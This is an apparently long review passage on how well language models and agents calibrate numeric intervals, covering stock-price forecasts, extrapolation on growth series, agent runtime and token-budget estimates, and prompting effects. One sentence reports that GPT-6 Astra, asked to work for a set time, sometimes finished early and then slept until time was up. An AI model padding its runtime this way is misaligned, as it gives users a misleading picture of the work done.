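Financial returns suit the study of intervals because outcomes arrive quickly and past volatility gives a reasonable idea of how wide an interval should be. *FinBench* (Ghosh and Devarakonda, 2026) proposes a benchmark in which models give an 80% interval for the change in a share's price between a set time and 3:55 pm, shortly before the New York market closes. Models receive only data available at the time of the forecast.

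Ghosh and Devarakonda have so far published a pilot with 33 forecasts. It covers three shares (Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia) on 15 January 2025 and six older models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. The shares of large technology companies tend to move together, so the 33 forecasts amount to far fewer independent tests. They present the pilot as a check that their software works and draw no conclusions about which models are better.

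The reported coverage of 81% to 83%, which would suggest nearly perfect calibration, cannot be a simple proportion of intervals that contained the true value. A model with three forecasts can only have coverage of 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%. GPT-4o, with nine forecasts, could have 78% or 89%, but not the reported 83%.

Oddly, GPT-4o's average interval score was 0.042 at 9:30 am, more than six hours before the target time, and the same at 3:30 pm, only 25 minutes before it. If prices move more or less at random, uncertainty grows with the square root of the time remaining, so the later intervals should have been about a quarter as wide. Either the model hardly narrowed its intervals, or it narrowed them and they missed the actual price. The pilot gives no usable estimate of coverage, but a larger version could test whether models adjust their intervals to the time remaining.

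### Series that grow and then turn

Many forecasts extend a series of past numbers. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) states that current evidence does not establish that language models do this better than specialised forecasting models. *Is Capability a Liability?* (Merrill, Lee and Karger, 2026) reports a class of series on which more capable language models do worse than less capable ones.

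They asked up to 30 models for five quantiles, from 10% to 90%, so the outer two form an 80% interval. They scored the whole forecast with the continuous ranked probability score and compared the scores with each model's standing on an index of general capability. In the table, a correlation of +1 means that more capable models always forecast better, and −1 means that they always forecast worse.

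| Series | Correlation of capability with forecast quality |
|---|---|
| Strategy game, shortest horizon | +0.67 |
| Strategy game, longest horizon | −0.42 |
| Simulated epidemics | −0.62 |
| Simulated linear growth with a sudden drop | +0.61 |
| COVID-19 cases | −0.54 |
| US house prices, three years ahead | −0.67 |
| Hyperinflation | −0.59 |
| Measles, 2 weeks ahead | +0.64 |
| Measles, 20 weeks ahead | −0.41 |

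The simulated series isolate the cause. In the simulated epidemics, cases grew exponentially until a public-health intervention brought them down. The models received 60 steps of growth as numbers without context and forecast up to 210 steps ahead. The more capable models recognised and extended the exponential trend, which put their 90% quantile far above the eventual outcome, while their 10% quantile stayed about where weaker models put it. A drop after linear growth did not cause this problem, because extending a straight line leads to much smaller errors.

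In one case, Claude Opus 4.6 forecast prices in Brazil during the hyperinflation of the late 1980s. It mentioned that a currency reform might stabilise prices but still extrapolated the trend, and its median forecasts were about seven million times too high.

This fault differs from the one in QuantSightBench. Raising only the upper bound widens an interval, and the more capable models still scored worse. Merrill and colleagues report scores instead of coverage, so we can't tell from their correlations how often the intervals contained the outcome. They also compute scores in the original units of the series, which can penalize overestimates far more than underestimates. Scoring on logarithms might change the ranking of the models, as it did for the European COVID-19 forecasts.

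The choice of series also matters. Growth had stopped in all of the COVID-19, housing and hyperinflation series, so even a sensible forecaster who allowed for continued growth would do badly on them. The measles test avoids this problem because Merrill and colleagues used every suitable season in US states from 1928 to 1962, 1,339 in all. However, the models in that test were given unlabelled numbers, so they could not take into account that measles outbreaks die out.

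These results are compatible with the QuantSightBench finding that newer models generally had better coverage than their predecessors, because most news questions don't involve exponential growth over long horizons. When a question does, a user has less reason to trust a better model's upper bound.

### Numeric questions against professional forecasters

Metaculus runs tournaments in which forecasting bots compete on questions about future events, and a team of ten professionals answers some of the same questions. For a numeric question, such as how many vehicles Tesla will deliver in a quarter, each participant submits a full probability distribution. The score depends on how much probability the participant placed near the actual outcome, so an overly narrow distribution scores very poorly when the outcome falls outside it.

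In the second quarter of 2025, the team of leading bots trailed the professionals by 23.2 points per question on numeric questions. In the spring 2026 tournament, it led them by 3.47 points on numeric questions but still trailed on yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions. The spring figure comes from only 21 numeric questions, and Metaculus advises giving little weight to comparisons this small. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals led by 0.26 points across all question types in the summer round, a difference that was not statistically significant.

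An improvement of this size would be hard to achieve with badly overprecise distributions, but it is weaker evidence about single models. The bots are systems built around language models, often with several research tools and repeated forecasts, and Metaculus averages the distributions of the ten best. If one bot expects 40 to 60 and another 60 to 80, their average covers 40 to 80, so a team's distribution can be reasonably wide even when each member's is too narrow. Metaculus averages the professionals' forecasts in the same way, so the comparison is fair, but the coverage of any one bot's intervals remains unknown.

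## Durations, costs and remaining budgets

Before handing a software bug to an AI agent (a language model that works in steps and uses tools), a company may want to know how long a developer would need to fix it, how long the agent will run, and how much of a budget it will use. All three rise with the difficulty of the job, but a job can rank low on one and high on another. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports that experts had sorted by the time a developer would need. Of the tasks rated at under 15 minutes, 6.7% used more tokens than the average task rated at over an hour.

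Most studies of these questions ask the model for a single number, so they can't measure whether its intervals are too narrow. The size of its errors still shows how wide a well-calibrated interval would have to be.

### The time a person would need

In *BRIDGE*, Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026) asked Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 how many minutes an expert would need for benchmark tasks. The prompts included the task description and reference points for easier and harder tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, the estimates bunched together and differed little between the longer tasks. On Cybench, a set of professional hacking challenges, the models ranked the tasks in roughly the right order but consistently overestimated the times.

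Both comparisons use imperfect reference values. The SWE-bench categories are expert estimates. The Cybench times are how long the first successful team took in a competition, which is probably faster than a typical expert. Some of the apparent overestimation may therefore come from comparing ordinary experts with these teams.

Liu and colleagues also used a statistical method to estimate human times solely from which models solved which tasks. On Cybench, 92.3% of the estimates were between half and double the actual time, so a range from half to double each estimate would have worked as a 90% interval on that benchmark. They left out tasks that no model had solved, which may have been the hardest to estimate. Few studies seem to have asked models for 80% or 90% ranges on human projects, so it is unclear how far the models' own ranges would fall short of that coverage.

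### The time an agent will run

*AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) is the largest test of runtime forecasts, with 222 tasks from 18 benchmarks, ranging from quiz questions to machine learning research. The researchers asked each agent how many minutes a task would take it, then timed the same agent on the task in a separate session with no time limit. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 ran in Claude Code, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra ran in Codex; both programs give a model its tools. The median forecast was 15 minutes for all three agents.

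| Agent | Median runtime | Forecasts that were too high | Typical miss | Average overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 13 minutes | 63% | 2.6 times | 1.3 times |
| GPT-6 Astra | 10 minutes | 66% | 2.9 times | 1.4 times |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 minutes | 83% | 3.8 times | about 3 times |

The typical miss is the average size of the error on a logarithmic scale, expressed as a factor, and it can be used to calculate a well-calibrated interval. Astra's typical miss is a factor of 2.9, so its average absolute error in natural logarithms is ln 2.9, or about 1.06. If the errors are normally distributed around zero, the average absolute error is 0.80 standard deviations, so the standard deviation is about 1.33. An 80% interval extends 1.28 standard deviations to each side, which is 1.71 in logarithms, or a factor of 5.5. A forecast of 15 minutes therefore becomes a range of roughly 3 to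 80 minutes. A 90% interval extends by a factor of 9 to each side, from under 2 minutes to 135.

That range is far wider than people usually give for a short job. Under the same assumptions, a range of 10 to 20 minutes would contain the actual runtime only about a fifth of the time.

Fatter tails hardly change the 80% interval. If the errors follow a Laplace distribution with the same average size, the factor is still about 5.5, because there are more small misses as well as more large ones. At the 90% level, however, the factor rises from 9 to almost 12.

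The assumption that the errors centre on zero matters more, because all three agents' forecasts were too high on average. A user who knew the average factor of overestimation could divide the forecast by it and would then need to allow only for the remaining scatter.

| Agent | 80% interval for a 15-minute forecast, bias ignored | The same, after correcting for bias |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 3.2 to 70 minutes | 2.6 to 52 minutes |
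| GPT-6 Astra | 2.7 to 83 minutes | 2.1 to 56 minutes |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.8 to 128 minutes | 1.1 to 23 minutes |

Sol's forecasts have the largest errors, but most of the upper part of its interval disappears once the bias is removed. The remaining scatter is large and about the same for all three agents. Some of it is beyond any forecaster's control, because an agent may take a different route each time and the provider's server speed may vary. These widths also pool very different kinds of work, so someone who knew how long an agent usually takes on similar tasks could probably give a narrower range.

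Astra is better at working for a set time than at predicting how long it will work. When Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked it to work for a given duration, its runtime typically differed from the request by a factor of only 1.18. But in 14 of the 158 runs whose transcripts they could classify, Astra appeared to finish early and then slept until the time was up.

### Why runtime is hard for a model to know

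In *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, Garikaparthi (2026) also found overestimates, on much shorter work. Garikaparthi gave models 68 tasks, such as writing a function or summarising a document, and most took seconds. The median estimate was 6.1 times the actual duration for GPT-5 and 3.6 times for GPT-4o. Two small open models gave median estimates that were too low, at 0.55 and 0.78 times the actual duration, and their estimates did not correlate significantly with actual durations.

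Training data contains a lot of information about how long tasks take people, but a model has no direct information about its own speed. Garikaparthi notes that the same 200 tokens of code might take 4 seconds on a data-centre chip and 20 on a home computer, and the prompt doesn't show which one is in use. Raising GPT-5's reasoning effort from low to high cut its median overestimate of task duration from 8.9 times to 3.8 times. Garikaparthi attributes this to the longer runs, which happened to bring the actual durations closer to the estimates.

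An early study by Ofengenden and Andriushchenko shows that a forecast can be accurate by luck. They asked Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 to rebuild existing programs from scratch, and both models forecast around an hour and a half for most of them. Opus 4.8 ran for 85 minutes on average, so its forecasts looked well calibrated. GPT-5.5 ran for 17.5 minutes, so its similar forecasts were about four times too high.

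The models' forecasts of how long they will take apparently account for their being faster than people, but not by enough. In another early experiment, Fable 5's estimates for a skilled professional were about four times as long as its estimates for itself, and Sol's were about three times as long.

Even after finishing a task, the agents relied on timestamps and other written time cues to estimate how long they had worked. On 23 tasks, Sol's estimates were typically off by a factor of 1.07 when it could see its full session, and by a factor of 5.4 after the researchers removed the time cues from the transcript. Most of the larger error came from short quiz questions.

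Runtime estimates can also be far too low. *How Long Will My Language Model Run?* (2026) tested predictions of how long a single generation call would take in 16 configurations. Without worked examples, a Qwen model's predictions averaged 99% below the measured time and GPT-OSS's averaged 90% below, while Claude's were always within a factor of two. With five examples, Claude's average error fell from 19% to 8%, close to the 6% of a simple linear regression. The duration of a single call is much less uncertain than that of a whole task, because the agent doesn't have to choose how to proceed.

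### Too many minutes, too few tokens

Agents' estimates of their own token use tend to be too low. Bai and colleagues let agents inspect the code and tools before estimating how many tokens a bug fix would take. Overall, every model underestimated its use, and the correlation between estimated and actual use was at most 0.39.

The same run can take fewer minutes and more tokens than predicted, because time and token use depend on different things. An agent's conversation grows with every step, and the model processes all of it again at the next step. Suppose each step adds 2,000 tokens. After 10 steps the model has processed 2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 10) = 110,000 tokens, and after 20 steps it has processed 420,000. An agent that predicts 10 steps and takes 20 will therefore use almost four times as many tokens as predicted.

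But reading is fast, and the agent spends most of its time writing and waiting for tools. If the model writes 1,000 of those 2,000 tokens at 80 tokens a second, 20 steps take about six minutes, with four spent writing and two waiting for tools at six seconds per step. If the agent had forecast 15 minutes because that seemed reasonable for this kind of job, its estimate would be more than double the actual time, even though it had expected only half as many steps. This explanation is untested, since the studies of time and of tokens used different tasks and mostly different models, but it shows that the two findings don't conflict.

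Token use also varies between runs of the same task. Bai and colleagues ran each model four times on every bug, and on average the largest run used about twice as many tokens as the smallest. If token use is lognormal, that implies a standard deviation of about 0.34 in natural logarithms. A forecaster who knew that a task typically uses a million tokens would then need a 90% interval from about 570,000 to 1.74 million. An agent that doesn't know the typical figure needs a wider interval. In the extreme cases, two runs of the same task differed by a factor of 30, so the real distribution probably has fatter tails than a lognormal.

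### Ranges for what remains

In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked agents directly for ranges, repeatedly as a task progressed. They recorded an agent doing a whole task, then replayed the recording up to a given step, told the model how much it had used so far and what the limit was, and asked for a lower and an upper bound on what it still needed. The model could instead answer "impossible" to indicate that the task could no longer succeed within the limit. They used recordings because estimating during the run would have used up tokens and changed the quantity being estimated.

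Three of the tasks had token budgets: fixing bugs from SWE-bench, answering questions by searching, and solving Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. In the fourth, the agent ran a simulated electronics distributor, and the ranges were for dollars, weeks and warehouse space. The table gives the share of ranges that contained the true remaining amount, counting only runs that eventually succeeded.

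| Model | Bug fixing | Search | Sokoban | Warehouse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 30.3% | 23.1% | 46.4% | 35.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.3% | 36.5% | 45.1% | 17.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23.2% | 20.7% | 8.8% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 44.3% | 21.4% | 36.0% | 24.7% |
| Qwen3 235B | 6.5% | 0.0% | 10.8% | 17.3% |

The prompts named no confidence level, so these low hit rates can't be read as shortfalls from 90%. They asked for a range "as tight as possible while still covering" the true amount. A model that prioritizes covering the amount would give a very wide range, while one that prioritizes tightness would give a narrow range that often misses. Even in the best case, the ranges missed about half the time, so users can't rely on them.

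Lin and colleagues' score doesn't favour 90% intervals either. A range that misses the true amount scores 0, and one that contains it scores 1 minus the range's width divided by the true amount, so a range as wide as the true amount also scores 0. A forecaster whose uncertainty is normal, with a standard deviation of 30% of the true amount, would score best with a range that contains the true amount only about 55% of the time. The models weren't told about the score, but its design means that a high score isn't a sign of good calibration.

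GPT-5.2's lead on bug fixing seems to come from wider ranges. Its average score was 0.115, against 0.160 for Opus 4.7. Dividing each score by the hit rate suggests that GPT-5.2's successful ranges were on average at least 74% as wide as the true amount, and Opus 4.7's at least 47%. This is tentative, because some of the published scores are inconsistent with the formula. For example, Gemini 3.1 Pro has a score of 0.313 on Sokoban and a hit rate of 8.8%, but an average score can't exceed the hit rate. GPT-5.2's hit rate is also uncertain, because it comes from only 37 successful runs and estimates from the same run are likely to hit or miss together.

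### Which way the ranges miss

When the ranges missed, they were usually too low. Lin and colleagues report this pattern for all 20 combinations of model and task at every stage of the work, although they write only "most" in one chart caption. They excluded re-read conversation from the token count for bug fixing, so it can't explain the result there. The agents must have underestimated how many more steps they would take or how long those steps would be.

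Failed runs may explain part of the underestimation. The prompt called for an estimate of how much the agent needed to finish successfully, but the analysis of misses seems to include runs that failed. A stuck agent often keeps trying, and Bai and colleagues found that models generally used more tokens on bugs no model could fix than on bugs every model fixed. A reasonable estimate of what success requires could therefore fall well below what a failed run used.

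The warehouse budgets may also have encouraged low answers. For runs that could succeed, Lin and colleagues set the limit on weeks to exactly what the run had used, and the limits on cost and space to between 1 and 1.2 times actual use. A model that assumed a more generous margin would guess too low. If it knew the rule, it could have subtracted what it had used so far from 83% and from 100% of each limit to get ranges that contained every answer. The best model's hit rate was 50.2%, but the paper gives one hit rate for three ranges, so this figure may understate how often each range was right. If all three had to be right and their misses were independent, each range was right about 80% of the time.

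Across the model–task combinations, the hit rate correlated with both the bias of the midpoint (−0.67) and a measure of whether the range was wide enough (0.62). Shifting the ranges upwards would therefore help, but many would still be too narrow.

Success at a task was only weakly related to estimating its cost well. Lin and colleagues report a correlation of about 0.35, which they describe in their introduction as between task success and hit rate, but later as between task success and judging whether the task is feasible. The correlation between success and hit rate, calculated from their published results, is about 0.44 across the 15 combinations with a success rate. This is entirely due to Qwen3 235B, which did badly at both, and the correlation among the other four models is about −0.06.

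A range for the remaining tokens can also mislead by implying that the task will be finished. In runs that eventually failed, the models still judged success feasible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. Stopping each run the first time the model judged success impossible would have saved 28% to 64% of the tokens used in failed runs, depending on the model, but would have lowered the overall success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

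### Token ranges scored at 90%

*TokenCast* (Ouyang, Yue and colleagues, 2026) scored agents' predicted ranges for their total token use as 90% intervals. Ranges given at the start of a task contained the actual total 52.7% of the time. If the errors were normal and centred on zero, the ranges would have needed to be about 2.3 times as wide to reach 90%. For comparison, the researchers trained a statistical predictor on records of earlier runs and widened its intervals according to its past misses. Those intervals contained the total 82.0% of the time, still below 90%.

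At the start, the agents' best guesses were not much worse than the predictor's. For GPT-5.4 on SWE-bench Verified, the agent's estimate was off by 152,000 tokens on average, and the predictor's by 144,000. With such similar errors, the agent would have needed intervals about as wide as the predictor's to reach the same coverage. Once the work was under way, the predictor's average error fell to 80,000 tokens, while the agent's fell only to 126,000.

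## What prompts, reasoning and model size change

A change to the prompt or the model can raise coverage by widening the ranges, or by bringing the estimates closer to the truth so that ranges of the same width contain more of the answers. Both help a user, but only wider ranges correct the overprecision. If the estimates improve while the ranges stay too narrow for the remaining errors, coverage will drop again when the questions get harder.

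### Asking for a different confidence level

In early 2025, Bahaj and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o-mini on questions with plain numeric answers. They took 3,262 questions about company finances from FinQA, 2,058 from two sets of medical exam questions, and 1,606 from MMLU, a broad test of academic and professional knowledge. They removed the options from multiple-choice questions. They asked each question five times at each of five confidence levels from 60% to 95%.

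The prompt described the lower bound as a number so low that the right answer had only a small chance of being below it, and the upper bound in the same way. It also told the model to put the bounds further apart the less sure it was. (The paper appears to give the small chance as 100 − c/2 for a level of c, which would be 55% at the 90% level instead of 5%. This is probably a misprint. If the prompts contained it, they contradicted themselves.)

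The table shows how often GPT-4o-mini's ranges contained the answer.

| Questions and prompt | 60% level | 70% level | 80% level | 90% level | 95% level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, plain prompt | 60% | 60% | 61% | 60% | 60% |
| Medical, step by step | 67% | 66% | 68% | 68% | 68% |
| MMLU, plain prompt | 69% | 68% | 68% | 68% | 67% |
| MMLU, step by step | 81% | 81% | 81% | 80% | 80% |
| FinQA, plain prompt | 17% | 16% | 18% | 19% | 21% |

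The requested confidence level made almost no difference to how often the ranges contained the true answer, except for a slight rise on FinQA. GPT-3.5 Turbo's results also barely changed, staying at about 48% on the medical questions and 59% on MMLU. Testing only the 60% level would have made GPT-4o-mini look perfectly calibrated on the medical questions and, with step-by-step reasoning, much too cautious on MMLU. Its ranges were much the same at the 95% level, where they were far too narrow.

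Bahaj and colleagues also found that the correlation between the requested level and the width of the range was within about 0.012 of zero in all of these tests. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because they pooled questions whose answers differ enormously in size. If a model doubled every range when the level went up, but one question in a hundred had ranges a million times as wide as the others, the correlation would still be only about 0.03. The medical set has this problem, since its largest answer, about six million, makes up nearly three quarters of the sum of all 2,058 answers. The flat hit rates are better evidence. When the researchers joined several of GPT-4o-mini's ranges into one wide range, it contained the answer much more often, so the model can't have been widening its ranges much when asked for a higher level.

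Epstein and colleagues found the same plateau in small models on Fermi questions. Qin and Andriushchenko tested newer and larger models, which widened their ranges at higher confidence levels, but not by enough. Ignoring the confidence level may therefore be mainly a fault of older or smaller models.

The width did vary with the kind of question. Bahaj and colleagues divided the width of each range by the bound with the larger absolute value. They found the widest ranges on FinQA, which also had the lowest hit rates, and the narrowest on MMLU, which had the highest. They conclude that the models have some awareness of what they don't know but can't adjust their confidence on instruction. However, this compares only three sets of questions, and the measure depends on the type of number. A range from 5 to 10 scores 0.5, while a range from −5 to 5 scores 2. FinQA includes negative answers, so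 some of its extra width may come from ranges that cross zero.

### Questions without their documents

The FinQA hit rates are only 6% to 21% across models and levels. People normally answer FinQA questions by reading a page of a company's financial report. The prompt Bahaj and colleagues describe includes the question but no report, so the models apparently had to answer without one.

Another of their experiments supports this reading. They added hints such as "I vaguely remember the answer is", followed by a random range generated near the true answer. The researchers meant the hints to mislead but acknowledge that they revealed information about the answer. GPT-4o-mini's coverage on FinQA rose from 18% to between 45% and 50%. On MMLU, where the question usually contains the information needed to answer it, coverage stayed between 64% and 69%.

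The FinQA results therefore can't show how well a model judges its uncertainty after reading a financial report, or that finance is harder for models than medicine. But missing information doesn't in itself justify low coverage, because a calibrated forecaster gives wider ranges when they know less. If a question asks how much an unidentified company's revenue grew, for example, a range from −30% to 60% would probably contain the answer for most large companies. The models gave ranges that were much too narrow given how little information they had.

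Uncertainty about units makes some of the questions close to impossible, though. If a report lists revenue in thousands of dollars, the answer key may contain 5,200 where a reader without the report would expect 5,200,000. A range that allowed for dollars, thousands and millions would be too wide to be useful, so the sensible response would be to decline. Misses on such questions are weak evidence of overprecision, and the paper doesn't report how common these questions are.

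### Step-by-step reasoning

Asking GPT-4o-mini to reason step by step raised its average coverage from 68% to 80% on MMLU and from 60% to 67% on the medical questions. The same prompt raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's coverage by less than one percentage point on FinQA and the medical questions and lowered it by about one point on MMLU.

The gain seems to have come from better estimates. In Bahaj and colleagues' charts, GPT-4o-mini's ranges on MMLU and the medical questions appear to become slightly narrower with reasoning, even though more of them contain the answer. This makes sense if many of the numeric MMLU questions call for calculation. A model that has to answer immediately can only guess the result, while one that writes out the steps often gets it exactly right, so even a very narrow range contains it. Where the reasoning went wrong, the ranges could still be as overprecise as before.

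### Combining and revising ranges

A model may give a different range each time it gets the same question, so Bahaj and colleagues tried combining several. They averaged the lower bounds and the upper bounds separately, or took the union, which runs from the lowest lower bound to the highest upper bound. They also showed GPT-4o-mini some of its earlier ranges, described them as answers from a group of people, and asked it to choose the most likely one and propose a better one.

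| Method (GPT-4o-mini) | FinQA | Medical | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single range | 18.3% | 60.3% | 68.0% |
| Average of three | 18.7% | 56.5% | 65.2% |
| Average of nine | 19.2% | 53.2% | 61.8% |
| Union of three | 33.9% | 70.6% | 76.1% |
| Union of nine | 55.0% | 81.8% | 84.6% |
| Model's choice from three | 18.1% | 60.6% | 67.5% |
| Model's new range after seeing three | 14.9% | 51.0% | 58.9% |

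Averaging lowered coverage on two of the three sets. Suppose the answer is 3, and a model twice gives a range from 3 to 3 and once a range from 1 to 2. The average runs from about 2.3 to 2.7, so it misses the answer even though two of the three ranges were right. One range in the wrong units can throw the average off by much more. Giving narrower ranges more weight lowered coverage further, to only 34% on MMLU with nine ranges.

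The union raised coverage everywhere because it contains every range that went into it. Bahaj and colleagues don't report how wide the unions were, so it is unclear whether they were narrow enough to be useful. A union also has no confidence level of its own. The nine ranges came from prompts with levels between 60% and 95%, and adding a tenth could only raise coverage, so a user would need questions with known answers to decide how many ranges to combine.

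Coverage hardly changed when the model chose among its earlier ranges, but it fell by 3 to 9 points when the model proposed new ones. Bahaj and colleagues contrast this with research on people, who they say do better after seeing other people's answers. The prompt's wording may be partly responsible, since asking for the most likely answer could lead a model to settle on one candidate, while good coverage requires a range that allows for several.

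### Larger models

The evidence on newer models comes from *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, which asked eleven models for 95% intervals for population statistics. It used 400 questions, 100 from each of four datasets. Nine of the models were reasoning models, and it tested most of these at low, medium and high reasoning effort. The other two had no reasoning mode.

Larger models had better coverage than smaller ones in the same family. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 42.6% against 9.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5, and GPT-5.2 reached 20.0% against 14.8% for a smaller version of GPT-5. Companies don't publish the sizes of these models, so the researchers inferred them from how each company markets its models. Coverage differed much more between the two flagship models, Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, than within the GPT-5 family, so size is not the only thing that matters.

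The larger Claude model's advantage seems to come mostly from better estimates. Opus 4.5's median error was about 23% of the true value, while Haiku 4.5's was about 91%. If errors were normally distributed around zero, these medians and the coverage rates would imply that Opus's intervals typically extended about 19% of the true value to each side, and Haiku's about 16%. This calculation is crude, because widths vary between questions and errors as large as Haiku's can't be symmetric when the quantity can't be negative. Still, it suggests that the two models' intervals were similar in width, although Haiku's errors were about four times as large. Under the same assumption, even Opus's intervals would have to be about 3.5 times as wide to reach 95% coverage.

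### More reasoning effort

More reasoning effort made the intervals significantly wider relative to the estimates without significantly changing coverage. Widening intervals slightly has little effect when coverage is this low. For example, if intervals that contain 20% of the true values become 10% wider, coverage rises by about two points.

The comparison is also distorted because some models answered different numbers of questions at different effort levels.

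| Model | No valid answer, low effort | No valid answer, high effort | Median error, low effort | Median error, high effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.8% | 1.8% | 23.6% | 22.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25.0% | 24.8% | 89.9% | 91.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 16.8% | 13.2% | 70.6% | 37.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 21.5% | 0.0% | 15.9% | 20.9% |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 88.8% | 0.0% | 5.9% | 24.2% |

At low effort, DeepSeek-Reasoner had only 2,000 tokens for thinking and usually ran out before giving an answer. The roughly 45 questions it did answer were probably the easy ones, which may be why its error appears to quadruple with more effort. Gemini 3 Pro has a milder version of the same problem. Comparing each model only on questions it answered at every effort level would remove this distortion. This difference in questions could also explain why intervals are wider at high effort, since harder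 questions should get wider intervals.

More reasoning effort helped GPT-5.2 most clearly. Its median error nearly halved, with most of the improvement between low and medium effort. The researchers suggest that reasoning can't make up for missing knowledge, because a model can only recombine what it learned in training. That would explain why Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 gained nothing in accuracy, but GPT-5.2 evidently had knowledge that it didn't use at low effort.

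Web search didn't reliably improve the estimates either. In a small trial with 25 questions per dataset, search increased Claude Sonnet 4.5's median error by 140% and Gemini 3 Pro's by 77%. GPT-5.2's error fell by about half, but this result came from only 32 questions and was not statistically significant. The effect on coverage was not reported.

Results were similar on Qin and Andriushchenko's forecasting questions, where higher effort clearly raised coverage for Opus 4.5 but produced small or inconsistent changes for the other models. On the statistics that Renda and colleagues used, effort had no consequential effect.

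Training a model to reason may matter more than how long it reasons on a given question. The best evidence is from LifeEval, the lifespan test by Michael and colleagues in which models state the chance that their own guess is right. The test prompted two DeepSeek models, V3 and R1, to reason step by step. Both models share the same base model, but DeepSeek gave R1 extensive training in reasoning.

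| | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Average actual chance of being right | 53.3% | 54.4% |
| Average stated chance | 63.7% | 57.2% |
| Rise in overconfidence with difficulty | 0.78 | 0.05 |

The last row is close to 0 if the stated chance fully follows the question's difficulty and close to 1 if it ignores difficulty. The two models' guesses were about equally good, and neither model could have scored above 56.8%. R1's advantage therefore came almost entirely from better judging how likely its guesses were to be right.

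This might not carry over to other questions, such as those about smoking rates or salaries, because there is no equivalent of the life tables for how wrong a model is likely to be about them. In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, the two models without a reasoning mode were about as overconfident as the reasoning models.

### Other ways of asking

Seaver, von Winterfeldt and Edwards found that the true value fell outside people's intervals far less often when they estimated probabilities for given values than when they stated quantiles. This suggests that the form of the question could matter more for language models than the prompt's wording.

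LifeEval uses a similar form, and its results can be read as intervals. Based on the chances the models stated, a range of 20 years either side of the guess was in effect an 80% interval, and it was too wide, the opposite of the usual fault. A range of one year either side was in effect a 34% interval and was much too narrow. Asking for chances instead of intervals may therefore help at the high confidence levels that users usually want. The subject of the questions could also explain the result, because Michael and colleagues did not ask the same models to state intervals for lifespans.

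*Had enough of experts?* (2024), which studies language models as a source of quantitative knowledge, describes the roulette method, which specialists use when interviewing experts. The expert distributes chips among bins that each cover a range of values. With 20 chips, each stands for a 5% chance. The expert has to decide whether to leave the outer bins empty, while someone who states two bounds may never think about values beyond them. There seems to be no published test of whether the roulette method gives language models better coverage than asking for two bounds.

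Renda and colleagues found little difference between asking for quantiles and asking for a distribution's parameters. Their comparison is also an indirect test of another idea from psychology, having people think of reasons why they might be wrong. Only the quantile prompt had a list of instructions to note limitations in the available information, state assumptions, and consider "plausible edge cases or alternative scenarios". If such reflection greatly widened the distributions, the two prompts should have given different results. The test is only indirect because the prompts differed in other ways too, and because it is easier to respond with stock phrases to a list of general considerations than to a request for specific reasons why an estimate is too high or too low.

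Michael and colleagues suggest prompts that encourage self-criticism but did not test any. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025) includes a prompt that warns against overconfidence, but the forecasts are percentage chances of events, so the results can't show whether such a warning widens the range a model gives for a quantity.

Few of the changes that researchers have tested clearly widen the ranges. Specifying a 90% level seems to widen them for recent models, though by much less than necessary, and taking the union of several ranges always widens them. Larger models and step-by-step reasoning seem to raise coverage mainly by improving the estimates, which helps least when the model lacks the information it needs. Step-by-step reasoning added 12 points to GPT-4o-mini's coverage on MMLU but only 2 on FinQA, where its ranges most needed to be wider.

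## Why the intervals come out narrow

Researchers have proposed several explanations for narrow intervals, some for language models and some originally for people. The explanations can all be true at once, but they predict different results when the confidence level, the reasoning or the form of the question changes.

### A slice of the distribution

Epstein and colleagues proposed a "perception tunnel" to explain why coverage in FermiEval hardly rose with the requested confidence level. They assume that a model has an implicit distribution for the unknown number, but each answer draws on only one continuous slice of it. The slice contains a share β of the probability, and its position varies randomly between answers. The model treats the slice as the whole distribution and reports the slice's quantiles as the bounds of its interval.

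Suppose a share I of the distribution lies below the slice. At a nominal level of 1 − α, the lower bound cuts off α/2 of the slice, and the upper bound leaves α/2 of it above. In terms of the full distribution, this gives

F(L) = I + βα/2 and F(U) = I + β(1 − α/2).

The interval therefore contains F(U) − F(L) = β(1 − α) of the distribution, wherever the slice is. If F is well calibrated, this is also the coverage. (Epstein and colleagues write the difference as (1 − α)/β at one point, which must be a slip, since that expression can exceed 1.) As the nominal level approaches 100%, coverage approaches β, so the level at which coverage plateaus estimates β. For GPT-4o-mini, this estimate is about 0.65.

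| Nominal level | Predicted coverage with β = 0.65 | GPT-4o-mini's coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 63% |
| 95% | 62% | 59% |
| 99% | 64% | 64% |

The theory fits the measurements reasonably well, given that chance typically moves each measured figure by about two points. But constant coverage of 62% at every confidence level would fit at least as well, because the theory predicts a rise of only six points over this range.

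Lower confidence levels test the theory harder. Bahaj and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini's ranges on medical questions contained the answer 60% of the time at the 95% level, which implies a β of about 0.63. Coverage at the 60% level should then have been 38%, but it was also 60%. On MMLU with step-by-step reasoning, coverage at the 60% level was 81%, higher than the formula allows for any β. The theory could still hold if the model put nearly all its probability on a single exact number for many of these questions, since it would then give the same range at every level. Otherwise, GPT-4o-mini seems to have ignored the level.

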